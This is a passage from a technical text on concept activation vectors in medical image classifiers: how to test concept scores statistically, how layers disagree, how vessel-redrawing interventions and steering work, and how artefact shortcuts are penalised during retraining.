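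This finding makes the concept vector results for dilation harder to interpret. If the segmentation places vessel edges differently in darker eyes, pigmentation affects both the measured width and the map that the classifier receives. The width vector could then partly reflect pigmentation, even though the classifier never receives a colour image.

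## Testing whether a score holds up

The 2019 retinopathy study repeated its regressions three times and got almost identical vectors. This shows that the fits were stable, but a stable vector can still partly reflect pigmentation, or disease in general. Other tests can rule out more, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
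| Comparison with chance | A score that a meaningless measure would also produce | A vector that reliably follows the wrong feature |
| Refitting on other infants | A result that depends on which infants were in the concept set | An error that affects every sample in the same way |
| Repeating at other layers | A result that appears at only one layer | A correlated feature that is present at every layer |
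| Changing the feature in the image | A response to anything the edit leaves unchanged | A response to whatever else the edit changes |

### Repetition and the t-test

In their 2018 breast tissue study, Graziani and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times, computing the scores each time. They used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5 and the average bidirectional relevance score (Br) differed from 0, the values expected for a concept with no consistent influence. The test divides the difference between the average and its expected value by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 30 scores divided by √30.

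They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. An analyst who tests six vessel measures on three logits runs 18 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60. With the correction, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/18 = 0.0028. Repeating the tests at five layers brings the total to 90 and lowers the threshold to 0.00056.

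The t-test assumes the 30 scores are independent, but refits on the same images are not. Suppose a feature has no influence, and concept sets from different groups of infants would give TCAV scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The analyst's only concept set gives 0.56, and refits on random parts of it have a standard deviation of 0.03. The t-value is then 0.06 / (0.03/√30) = 11. With 300 refits it would be 35, and the analyst could make the p-value as small as desired by running more. Yet more than half of all concept sets would give a score at least this far from 0.5.

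Nicolson and colleagues used a different version of the test, based on Kim and colleagues' original method. They fitted 30 vectors for each concept, each with the same concept images but a new set of random comparison images. As a baseline, they fitted vectors that separated one random set from another. They counted a concept as meaningful if its average TCAV score differed from the baseline average with a p-value below 0.01. This accounts for the choice of comparison images but not concept images.

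Comparing averages can also mislead when the gradients of a class all point in much the same direction, because almost any vector then scores near 0 or 1. Suppose half of the random vectors score 0.05 and half score 0.95, while the concept vector scores 0.95 every time. The random average is 0.5, and with 30 vectors of each kind the t-value is about 5.5, far beyond the threshold. But every random vector's score is as far from 0.5 as the concept vector's. A safer test is to count how many random vectors score at least as far from 0.5 as the concept vector.

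### Shuffling the concept measure

A permutation test makes this kind of comparison using the analyst's own images. The earlier check with random numbers tested whether the regression could fit noise, and this one tests the sensitivity:

1. Fit the curvature vector and compute the average sensitivity of interest, such as that of the plus logit minus the pre-plus logit.
2. Shuffle the curvature values between infants, leaving the activations, grades and test images as they are.
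3. Refit the vector in exactly the same way, including the choice of any ridge penalty, and recompute the average sensitivity.
4. Repeat the shuffle at least 999 times and compute the p-value.

If k of the B shuffles give an average sensitivity at least as far from zero as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 7 such results in 999 shuffles, p is 8/1,000 = 0.008, which is below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.0028 for 18 tests. The smallest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001. For 90 tests the corrected threshold is about 0.00056, so an analyst needs at least 1,799 shuffles for any result to pass.

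An infant's images must stay together, as in the earlier splits. If infants have different numbers of images, the analyst can either swap values only between infants with the same number of images or use one image per infant.

The analyst shuffles curvature values only among eyes of the same grade: normal, pre-plus or plus. Curvature is higher in eyes with plus disease, so shuffling across grades would break the link between curvature and disease as well as the link between curvature and the activations. A vector that reflects only disease in general would then easily beat vectors fitted to the shuffled values.

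Suppose three normal infants have tortuosity indices of 1.02, 1.03 and 1.05, and three infants with plus disease have 1.12, 1.15 and 1.18. Shuffling within grades prevents a normal infant from being given the value 1.18, which could happen in an unrestricted shuffle. The three values in each grade can be ordered in six ways, which makes 36 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/36, or about 0.028. The p-value has a similar limit if the analyst tests the plus grade alone in a collection with very few plus infants.

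Shuffling within grades works best if the analyst fits the pattern vector with a separate term for grade. Without that term, every shuffled vector would still contain the difference between normal and diseased eyes. Since the plus logit responds strongly to that difference, the shuffled vectors could have higher sensitivities than the real one even if the network used curvature. With the term, the shuffled sensitivities average about zero. The analyst should also keep the pattern at its original length, because scaling a weak pattern to length one would enlarge its noise.

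Passing the permutation test can rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the network uses curvature, because curvature may be entangled with another feature that the network does use. The average sensitivity along the pattern vector equals the slope of a line that predicts **ḡ** · **a** from curvature with grade held fixed, where **ḡ** is the average gradient over the test images. If wider vessels raise the output and tend to be more curved within each grade, this slope is positive even if the network doesn't use curvature.

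### How much the vector changes between fits

Refitting the vector on new samples shows how much a result depends on the particular images used. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* analysed such refits for CAVs, holding the concept images fixed and varying the number N of random comparison images. It proved that, under mild conditions, the sum of the variances of a vector's entries falls in proportion to 1/N as N becomes large. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

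The experiments used 10 to 300 comparison images, with 50 vectors fitted at each size and the process repeated ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, for image, table and text data and for models that combine images with text. Using ten times as many comparison images therefore reduces the variance to about a tenth and the standard deviation to about a third.

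However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling or hardly fell at all. The paper attributes this mainly to images with a sensitivity near zero. Suppose 60 of a class's 100 images have a clearly positive sensitivity, 20 have a clearly negative one, and the other 20 have a true sensitivity of exactly zero. If those last 20 have similar gradients, a small error in the vector gives them all the same sign. The score is then 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.10 no matter how many comparison images are used.

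### One large fit or several small ones

The paper recommends getting a stable TCAV score by dividing the comparison images into several groups, fitting a vector to each, and averaging the scores. In a test with 2,000 comparison images, dividing them into more groups made the average score more stable. To get a stable vector, the paper recommends a single large fit, made by subtracting the average activations of the comparison images from those of the concept images.

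Schnoor and colleagues argue against dividing the images, because vectors fitted to fewer images are noisier and their votes move towards 0.5. In an example using their formulas, one image has a true sensitivity of 0.02, which is positive, so the correct vote is 1. The estimated sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.02 when the vector is fitted to all 400 available images, and 0.04 when it is fitted to 100.

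| Method | Average vote | Standard deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, vote of 0 or 1 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Four vectors, votes averaged | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| One vector, smooth vote matched to the four-vector average | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| One vector, smooth vote equal to the probability of a positive sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Dividing the images makes the vote more stable but moves it further from 1. The matched smooth vote has the same average as the four-vector method and varies less. Schnoor and colleagues estimate that matching typically reduces the variance by about a third.

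In their test on bird photographs, they fitted the vectors to 40, 160 or 400 images. The variance of the vectors fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of images, while the variance of the class scores generally fell more slowly. For some of the smooth scores, the error rose slightly with more images when measured against the reference that gave each species equal weight, as the species bias described earlier became more visible.

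The disagreement over dividing the images matters only for scores based on signs. A mean sensitivity is a dot product, so averaging it over four vectors gives the same result as computing it once along the average of those vectors.

### What carries over to regression

The problem with votes near zero affects the TCAV score however the analyst fits the vector.

The 1/N rule should also hold for pattern vectors, and for regressions with many more images than activations, but N should be the number of infants, not images. If 100 infants give a sensitivity with a standard deviation of 0.05, halving that standard deviation to 0.025 would take about 400 infants. The rule isn't reliable when there are more activations than images, because each new sample can put the least-squares vector in a different part of the activation space.

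A regression has no comparison set, and every image needs a concept measure, so the recommendation to add easily obtained comparison images doesn't apply. Resampling infants changes the whole concept set, so it covers more of the uncertainty than replacing only the comparison images.

Even resampling infants can't show whether the vector would hold for another hospital's images. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) fitted CAVs for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) on two large collections of chest X-rays, using batches of 250 images with the label and 250 without. Averages of several vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 when they came from the same collection, but only 0.41, an angle of 66 degrees, when they came from different ones. Random vectors would have a similarity of about zero, so the two collections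 do share part of the direction. But an analyst with only one collection would have seen the 0.97 and could have concluded that the vector was almost exact.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept Activation Vectors* that CAV scores can depend strongly on the comparison images, and that someone could deliberately distort the scores by choosing those images. In a regression, someone could do something similar by leaving images out of the concept set. Selective choices are easier to detect if researchers fix the selection rule before computing any sensitivities and publish it.

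### Why layers can disagree

Nicolson and colleagues base their claim that concept vectors can't be consistent across layers on a proof. It shows that fixed vectors at two layers can have exactly the same effect only under very restrictive conditions. Let f be the function that turns the earlier layer's activations into the later layer's, **u** the concept vector at the earlier layer and **v** the one at the later layer. The vectors are consistent if, for every possible set of activations **a**,

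f(**a** + **u**) = f(**a**) + **v**

Since **v** is the same for every **a**, differentiating both sides with respect to **a** gives

f′(**a** + **u**) = f′(**a**)

The slope of f must therefore repeat with every step of **u**, so f must be a linear function, possibly with a repeating wave of period **u** added. A neural network could compute such a function, but we have no reason to expect it to.

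The usual building blocks of networks don't meet the condition. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 doesn't change it. Because the change depends on the starting activation, no fixed vector at the later layer can reproduce the step.

For a single image, the sensitivity along **u** at the earlier layer equals the sensitivity along **Ju** at the later one, where **J** is the matrix of derivatives of f at that image. But **J** changes from image to image, while the fitted vector at the later layer stays the same.

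Nicolson and colleagues also tested the idea on a photograph classifier. They added the stripes vector at one layer, ran the activations through to the next layer, and compared the result with adding that next layer's stripes vector directly. The two results differed, although less than with random vectors. Some difference remained even when they adjusted the later vector to match as closely as possible.

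### How often layers disagree

To measure disagreement, Nicolson and colleagues checked at each layer whether a concept's TCAV score was above or below the average for random vectors. Their consistency score is

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average) − 1|

The score is 1 if all eight layers are on the same side, 0.5 if six are above and two below, and 0 if they are evenly split.

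The average score was 0.841 for the network trained on artificial pictures of shapes and 0.868 for six classes and 16 concepts in the photograph classifier, which means that on average about 92% and 93% of the layers were on the majority side. If the side were random for each of eight layers, the average score would be 0.27. Most concepts were fairly consistent, but 23% of concept-class combinations in the shapes network and 14% in the photograph classifier scored 0.5 or lower.

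The influence of some features changed sign between layers, even though the classifiers behind the vectors were accurate at both. In the shapes network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, while its classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer tested. The negative result is more plausible because a cross can't be a square, but an analyst of a medical network wouldn't know in advance which sign was correct.

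In the melanoma classifier, a ruler in the photograph seemed to count towards malignancy at one layer and against it at a later one. The accuracies at those two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so they were no basis for trusting one result over the other. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the ruler.

If the sensitivity changes sign between layers, an analyst should not claim a direction for the effect until another test settles it. Agreement across layers is reassuring, but the layers could all share the same error because they process the same images. If curved vessels are also wide throughout the concept set, the curvature vector can partly reflect width at every layer.

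### Redrawing the vessels

The analyst can change the feature in the image and compare the network's outputs before and after, which does not require choosing a layer or a vector. For the retinopathy network, changing the feature means redrawing the vessel map.

One way to increase a gently wavy vessel's curvature is to multiply each centreline point's distance from the straight line between the ends by 1.5, then redraw the vessel at its original width along the new centreline. Curvature rises by about 50% while the width and the ends stay the same. But the vessel also becomes longer, which would raise a tortuosity index of 1.04 to about 1.09, so this edit can't separate the effect of curvature from that of tortuosity.

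A second edit replaces each wave with two waves of half the height and half the length. This doubles the curvature without changing the vessel's length, width or ends, but it also doubles the number of bends. If both edits raise the plus logit, neither the extra length alone nor the extra bends alone can explain both increases.

The analyst should then run the measuring software on the redrawn maps to see what else changed. For example, new bends can make neighbouring vessels touch, which changes the number of crossings. Redrawing each map without changing the curvature is also useful. If that alone changes the output, the network is responding to the drawing method, perhaps because the new edges are smoother.

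Each eye serves as its own control, so the test needs fewer infants than a comparison between groups. Suppose redrawing one eye from each of 40 infants raises the plus logit by 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√40 = 0.047, and the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.21.

The analyst can also test the concept vector by comparing this measured change with the predicted one. If the sensitivity is 0.13 logits per standard deviation of curvature and the edit raises curvature by two standard deviations, the predicted change is 0.26 logits. If the sensitivities are informative about individual eyes, eyes with larger predicted changes should also have larger measured changes.

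### When the output saturates

A concept vector can point in exactly the right direction and still give a poor prediction, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose the plus logit depends on curvature c, measured in standard deviations above the average normal eye, as

h(c) = 2c for c between 0 and 1, and h(c) = 2 for c above 1

The logit rises until the vessels are clearly curved and then stays level. The table shows what happens when the analyst redraws two eyes:

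| | Slightly curved eye | Very curved eye |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature before the edit | 0.5 | 2 |
| Plus logit before the edit | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Curvature after the edit | 2.5 | 0 |
| Change predicted from the gradient | +4 | 0 |
| Actual change in the plus logit | +1 | −2 |

The gradient overestimates the effect fourfold in the slightly curved eye. In the very curved eye, the gradient is zero, as if curvature didn't matter, although straightening the vessels removes all the evidence for plus. If every plus eye had a curvature above 1, the TCAV score for that class would be 0, because sensitivities of zero don't count as positive. A reader could easily take that score to mean that curvature counts against plus.

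Making the edit in small steps shows where the gradient's prediction fails. From 0.5 to 1, each step of 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, as the gradient predicts, but further steps don't change it. Averaging the gradients along the whole path from 0.5 to 2.5 gives 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

A third measurement helps to locate the cause of a mismatch. The analyst moves the original image's activations along the concept vector by the amount that should correspond to the edit, and runs the remaining layers. These invented cases show how to read the results:

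| Predicted from the gradient | After moving the activations | After redrawing the vessels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | The prediction holds for this edit |
| 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.06 | The output saturates |
| 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.05 | The vector contains another feature, or the edit changed one |

To investigate the last case, the analyst can compare the concept vector with the shift in activations that the edit caused, as Pahde and colleagues did for timestamps and bird parts. If the two directions differ and the edit barely changed the other vessel measures, the vector is the more likely source of the problem.

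An intervention also has limits, because the redrawn vessels may not look like those of any real infant, and a network can respond unpredictably to images unlike its training data. Keeping the edits small and within the range of curvature seen in real eyes reduces this risk.

### Edited chest X-rays

Editing one feature of a photograph or X-ray usually requires a network that generates images. Maksudov and colleagues used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They fitted their concept vectors in this compressed representation, then added or subtracted a vector and reconstructed the X-ray. In their example image, doing this with the vector for an enlarged heart made the heart larger or smaller.

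They then compared the area that had changed with boxes marking the abnormality. Their measure of overlap divides the area shared by the two regions by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The baseline was Latent Shift, an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradient to decide how to change the compressed representation. These are the results for averaged vectors from one of the collections:

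| Finding | Latent Shift | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Atelectasis | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The concept vector was better only for the enlarged heart, where the averaged vector from the other collection scored just 0.219. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reproduces small features poorly, and that small abnormalities are harder to capture because their location varies.

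The experiment can't confirm a sensitivity because it tests where the image changed, not whether a classifier's output changed with it. The concepts were also diagnoses rather than measured features, so a vector fitted to the label "enlarged heart" may include anything else that is common in those patients. To test a classifier this way, an analyst would have to run it on the edited X-rays, measure the heart's width in each, and check that the rest of the image stayed the same.

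### Which other features should change

Sometimes it isn't obvious whether other features should stay the same. In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) deal with this by specifying which concepts influence which others. They tested their method on a network that classified celebrities in photographs as young or not. In their causal model, age influences whether a person has grey hair or wears glasses. They used a second network to edit the photographs to match the chosen concepts, then ran the classifier on the edited versions.

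In two example photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, adding glasses didn't change the classifier's answer. Adding grey hair changed the answer from young to old for the man but not for the woman.

A third example shows how much the causal model can affect the score. When the researchers made a woman in a photograph older without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still judged her young. When they also added grey hair, glasses or both, it judged her old. Their causal model gave a probability of 0.121 that making her older would change the answer, because older people sometimes have grey hair or glasses. With fewer assumptions about how the concepts affect each other, the probability was between 0.121 and 0.138. Assuming that the concepts don't affect each other, it was zero.

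These are individual examples, and the editing network may have changed more than the requested details. The researchers also used a language model to help decide which concepts influence which, so the causal model could be wrong.

Redrawing retinal vessels with more curvature at constant width tests whether the network responds to curvature itself. Letting width increase with curvature, as it usually does in patients' eyes, tests how the output changes as the disease gets worse. A network that responds only to width would change its output in the second test but not the first, so showing that a network uses curvature requires the constant-width edit.

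## Results in other images, and correcting a model

Other research groups have computed bidirectional relevance scores (Br) for networks that classify nerve cells and breast tissue. In both cases, the scores closely matched the correlation between each feature and the network's output, which is much simpler to calculate.

### Nerve cells on a ridged surface

In *Sensitivity of CNN image analysis to multifaceted measurements of neurite growth*, Vecchi, Mullan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that predicts whether mouse nerve cells grew on a smooth surface or on one with parallel ridges. Neurites, the thin branches of nerve cells, tend to follow the ridges. In tests, the network correctly classified 95% of 2,604 microscope images.

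The researchers traced the neurites of 240 cells and computed six measures. One of them, the alignment index, divides the neurites' total length by the length they cover in the direction of the ridges, so perfect alignment gives 1. The median was 1.24 on the ridged surface and 1.47 on the smooth one. The researchers trained five versions of the network, each on a different four-fifths of the images, and computed Br for each measure in each version:

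| Measure | Size of correlation with output | Br in the five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment index | 0.53 | Negative in all five |
| Alignment variation between branches | 0.30 | Negative in all five |
| Number of branches | 0.14 | Inconsistent |
| Branches per 100 µm | 0.14 | Inconsistent |
| Total length | 0.05 | Inconsistent |
| Variation in branch length | 0.05 | Inconsistent |

The negative scores mean that better-aligned neurites push the classifier towards "ridged", as they should. If each version's sign were random, all five would agree one time in 16. But any two versions shared three-quarters of their training images, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from five independent results.

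The scores added little information beyond the correlations. Vecchi and colleagues set a minimum correlation of 0.2 for interpreting a score, and only the two measures that met it had consistent scores. This rule also excludes the cases where a concept score could be most useful. Suppose the output is c − 2d, where c and d are features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The output has zero correlation with c because the direct effect of c cancels the association through d. The rule would exclude c even though the output depends on it.

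The R² values behind the scores may also be too high. The regression used 128 pooled activations and at most 240 cells, and the paper doesn't mention testing it on cells left out of the fit. On the cells used for the fit, replacing the activations with random noise would still give an R² of about 128/239 = 0.54.

In a separate regression, the six measures together explained 40% of the variation in the network's output. The researchers suggest that the network also responds to features they didn't trace, such as neurite thickness and fine curvature.

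### A second breast tissue classifier

In *An interpretable semi-supervised framework for patch-based classification of breast cancer*, El Shawi, Kilanava and Sakr (2022) trained a network to detect invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer. They started with 12,000 labelled patches of tissue and used ten simpler classifiers to label more, keeping only the ones on which enough classifiers agreed. The extra patches raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, from 0.843 to 0.865.

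They measured the nuclei in 100 patches from a collection with outlined nuclei. The size and shape measures didn't correlate with the network's output, so they computed scores only for three texture measures. Contrast had a correlation coefficient of 0.44 with the output and a Br of 1, while the texture measure called correlation had a coefficient of −0.38 and a Br of −1. El Shawi and colleagues note that the scores agree with the coefficients, so Br again confirmed the result of the simpler calculation.

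Even that confirmation is uncertain, because two measures scored −1 and 1, the opposite ends of the scale. If the researchers divided every score by the largest absolute value, the two original scores must have been equal in size. If they instead stretched the scores so that the lowest became −1 and the highest 1, the scaling could have produced the signs. For example, original scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would become −1, 0 and 1. The paper's formula for Br also swaps the mean and standard deviation, although its description in words is correct.

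The two breast tissue studies agree on the signs for contrast and for the correlation measure. The angular second moment, which is higher for uniform nuclei, counted against tumour in Graziani and colleagues' network but had a positive correlation with the output here (0.32). The networks, tissue and tasks all differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to generalise from either study to breast cancer classifiers as a whole.

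### Searching thousands of concepts

A concept score is most useful when it disagrees with plain correlation and a test on altered images can show which is right. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* includes such a test. The paper studies models that take images and text as input and produce text, so an analyst can ask one whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant.

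The method, visual concept ranking (VCR), has four steps:

1. A separate vision-language model, which places images and words in the same space, compares every image with every word on a long list. The cosine similarity between an image and a word serves as the concept measure.
2. For each word, a ridge regression from the multimodal model's activations to these similarities gives a concept vector.
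3. The word's score is the average sensitivity along this vector, computed on the log-probability of the answer "malignant".
4. The analyst repeats the procedure on resampled sets of images and tests whether each word's average score differs from zero, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of words.

Nobody has to measure or label a feature by hand, so an analyst can test 20,000 words at once. Going from 500 words to 20,000 added eight seconds to a run of about a minute. Even with the corrected threshold of 0.0000025 for 20,000 words, the test has the weakness described earlier for t-tests on repeated fits to the same images.

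### Testing concept ranking against known effects

To test the method, the researchers made artificial pictures with eight pairs of features, such as squares and circles. They fine-tuned copies of a multimodal model, OpenFlamingo-4B, on sets of pictures that varied in how strongly each feature was linked to the label "positive". They measured each feature's actual effect as the model's average probability of "positive" on pictures with the feature minus its average on pictures without it. The test pictures contained every combination of the two features in a pair equally often, so the presence of one did not predict the presence of the other.

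Across 800 results, the VCR scores correlated at 0.53 with the actual effects. For six of the eight pairs, the correlation was above 0.6. The method failed for the two pairs about position (left or right, and top or bottom). For two of the successful pairs, the researchers chose the concept words after seeing which ones scored highest, for example replacing "empty" and "filled" with "loops" and "spots". This makes the results for those pairs look better than an analyst could expect when choosing the words in advance.

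In this test, simply correlating the word similarities with the model's output worked slightly better than VCR. VCR did better when the researchers changed how the features occurred together between fine-tuning and analysis. During fine-tuning, feature A was present in every positive picture and no negative one, while feature B was present in 10% of positive pictures and 90% of negative ones. If the model used B at all, it should therefore have learned to treat it as evidence against "positive". In the pictures used for the analysis, B was present in 80% of positive pictures and 20% of negative ones. VCR gave B a negative score in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for plain correlation.

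For example, suppose one activation carries A and another carries B, both features have a variance of 1, and the model's output is 2A − B. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6 in the analyst's pictures, the covariance of the output with B is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = +0.2, so B appears to raise the output. The regression vector for B is (0, 1), which gives the correct sensitivity of −1. The pattern vector is (0.6, 1), which gives +0.2, the same wrong sign as the correlation. Holding A fixed when fitting the pattern, as described earlier, would give the correct sign.

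The 92% figure is how often the score for B was negative, not how often it matched a measured effect. A predicted the label perfectly during fine-tuning, so some models may have ignored B, and their correct score for B would then have been zero. The result is still good evidence that VCR can avoid being misled by a correlation that exists only in the analyst's images.

### Ink marks, scalps and wires

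The researchers next applied VCR to a smaller version of the model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, using photographs of skin lesions. The words that most increased the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The photographs most similar to these words showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so ink can indicate that a doctor already found the lesion suspicious.

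The scores also suggested that for darker skin, the ink-related words mattered whether or not the prompt included example cases with answers, while for lighter skin they mattered only without examples. The researchers tested this by adding four purple dots to generated pictures of skin with no lesion. As expected from the scores, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" in every situation except lighter skin with examples in the prompt.

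For OpenFlamingo-4B, words such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". Generated pictures with a face or scalp in the background also got lower probabilities than those with plain skin. A model with such a bias could miss cancers on the head. But changing the background changes much of the picture at once, so this test is less specific than adding dots.

In chest X-rays, "wiring" was one of the top words for an abnormal image. The most similar images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, signs that someone already thought the patient was ill. The researchers didn't edit these X-rays, so this result remains a hypothesis.

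The ink marks are the clearest case here of a concept score leading to a finding that an experiment then confirmed. They also show a drawback of automatic labels, since a reader who took "purpura" literally would have concluded that the model was responding to bleeding under the skin. An analyst using this method has to look at the images associated with a label to learn what it means, whereas a measure such as vessel curvature has a known formula.

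### Steering a radiology model

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested their company's radiology model by steering, which means moving its activations a long way along each concept vector.

The directions for 17 findings in chest X-rays and 24 in images of bones and joints were pattern vectors, each fitted to labels of whether the finding was present and scaled to length one. On unseen images, they separated cases with a finding from cases without it well, with an average AUC of 0.87 for chest findings and 0.90 for bone and joint findings.

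For the steering test, the researchers took images without a finding and added or subtracted its direction while the model processed the image and the question. They then measured how the logit of the finding's first word fragment changed. At strength 1, the step was as long as the average activation vector itself. Four of the findings show the range of results:

| Finding | AUC | Subtracting, strength 1 | Adding, strength 1 | Adding, strength 2 |
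|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Fracture | 0.800 | −8.86 | +1.54 | +1.52 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | −3.70 |
| Atelectasis | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |

Subtracting a finding's direction lowered the logit for all 41 findings. Adding the direction raised the logit at both strengths for eight chest findings and 11 bone and joint findings. Mall and colleagues conclude that the model uses these 19 directions, and that the other 22 are reliable for detecting and suppressing a finding but not for inducing it.

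The conclusion about suppression is doubtful. For 21 of those 22 findings, the logit fell whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction. Adding the direction for atelectasis lowered its logit more than subtracting it did. Such a large step may disrupt the model's processing in any direction. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would show how much of the drop comes from disruption, but the steering results include no such comparison.

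The 19 findings that responded in both directions are more convincing, because general disruption would not normally raise a logit in one direction and lower it in the other. But the measured word fragment isn't always specific to the finding. Joint space narrowing, joint effusion and joint replacement all start with the same word, so a higher logit for "joint" doesn't show which of them the model would name.

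Steering provided evidence that being able to decode a finding doesn't guarantee being able to control the output with it. Among chest findings, those that responded to steering in both directions had a higher average AUC than the rest (0.93 compared with 0.82), but among bone and joint findings they had a lower one (0.87 compared with 0.92). A loose body was almost perfectly decodable, yet adding its direction didn't make the model more likely to name it.

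### Penalising an unwanted sensitivity

If a network responds to a feature it should ignore, such as ink or image brightness, developers can use the concept vector to retrain it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced a method called Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), which adds the squared sensitivity to the training loss:

L = L(class) + λ (Σₖ mₖSₖ)²

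L(class) is the usual classification loss, Sₖ is the sensitivity of class k's logit along the unwanted vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The numbers mₖ determine which classes the penalty covers. Setting mₖ to 1 for one class and 0 for the others corrects only that class, which is useful if the feature is a legitimate clue for another class.

Setting every m to 1 doesn't work well, because positive and negative sensitivities can cancel. With sensitivities of −1, 0.2 and 1.5 for the three retinopathy grades, the sum is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.49. With sensitivities of −1, 0 and 1, the penalty would be zero even though the network responds strongly. Dreyer and colleagues therefore randomly set each m to 1 or −1 for every image. On average, the penalty then equals the sum of the squared sensitivities, which is 1 + 0.04 + 2.25 = 3.29 in the first example and 2 in the second.

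The developers keep the chosen layer and all earlier ones fixed during this retraining. Otherwise, the network could encode the unwanted feature in a different direction, where the penalty would no longer apply.

The researchers tested the method on networks they had deliberately trained to use artefacts. In skin photographs, they hid a barely visible text message in the least significant bits of the pixel values. In X-rays of children's hands, they increased the brightness. Each artefact appeared in only one class, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. The researchers also added timestamps to everyday photographs and used an existing link in photographs of celebrities, where people wearing collars were less likely to have blond hair.

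They compared RR-ClArC with a method that penalises attention to marked regions of the image. That method reduced the influence of the timestamps and collars, but it tended to fail for the hidden message and the brightness, which have no location to mark. Judging by heatmaps, RR-ClArC reduced the networks' use of the artefacts most reliably across the four datasets. According to Delzer and Bender, it also outperformed two older concept-vector methods in most of the original tests.

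One of the older methods removes the unwanted feature from the activations without retraining. If **v** is the feature's direction and z is the average position along **v** of images without the feature, the method moves every image's activations to position z along **v**. For example, if an image has activations (2, 1), **v** is (0.8, 0.6) and z is 1, the image's position along **v** is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The method therefore subtracts 1.2**v**, leaving (1.04, 0.28). The method also removes any clinical information along **v**, for every class.

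RR-ClArC depends just as much on the right vector. In the earlier example with two activations, one model used the feature but had zero sensitivity along the regression vector, so the penalty would change nothing. In the tests with added artefacts, pattern vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average shift the artefact caused, while vectors from linear classifiers and regressions stayed below 0.6.

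A low sensitivity after retraining does not prove that the network has stopped relying on the artefact, because the penalty lowers sensitivity directly. The better test is to run the corrected network on pairs of images with and without the artefact and check whether its predictions still differ.

### Correction with few images

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under harder conditions, using small datasets in which the unwanted feature was very strongly linked to the class, including in the images used to tune each method. The methods included RR-ClArC and the older method that removes a direction, as well as two common methods that rebalance or reweight groups of images without using explanations.

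The methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which doesn't use concept vectors. An image generator edits each training image until the network classifies it differently. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. For a retinal network, this might mean adding a blurred image of a normal eye that the network graded as plus only after the blurring. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

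All the methods except CFKD need labels for the unwanted feature. In the study, getting these labels automatically by grouping similar heatmaps worked poorly for complex features and when some groups were very small.

Small groups also make it hard to choose settings such as λ. Suppose a validation set has 100 images, but only two show a diseased eye without the artefact. The accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image can decide which setting looks best. This would be a serious problem in retinopathy, where plus disease is rare.

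### Adding and removing features during training

Graziani and colleagues proposed correcting the model earlier, during training, with wanted features as extra tasks and unwanted ones as adversarial targets. For a wanted feature such as vessel curvature, an additional output predicts the measured value, and its error is added to the training loss. This encourages the layers shared by both outputs to encode curvature.

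For an unwanted feature, such as staining in tissue, an additional output also tries to predict the feature, but the shared layers learn to make that prediction fail. The combined loss for the shared layers is

L = L(class) + α L(wanted) − β L(unwanted)

where L(wanted) and L(unwanted) are the prediction errors, and α and β set how much each one counts. The minus sign rewards the shared layers for a large error on the unwanted feature, while the additional output itself keeps trying to reduce that error.

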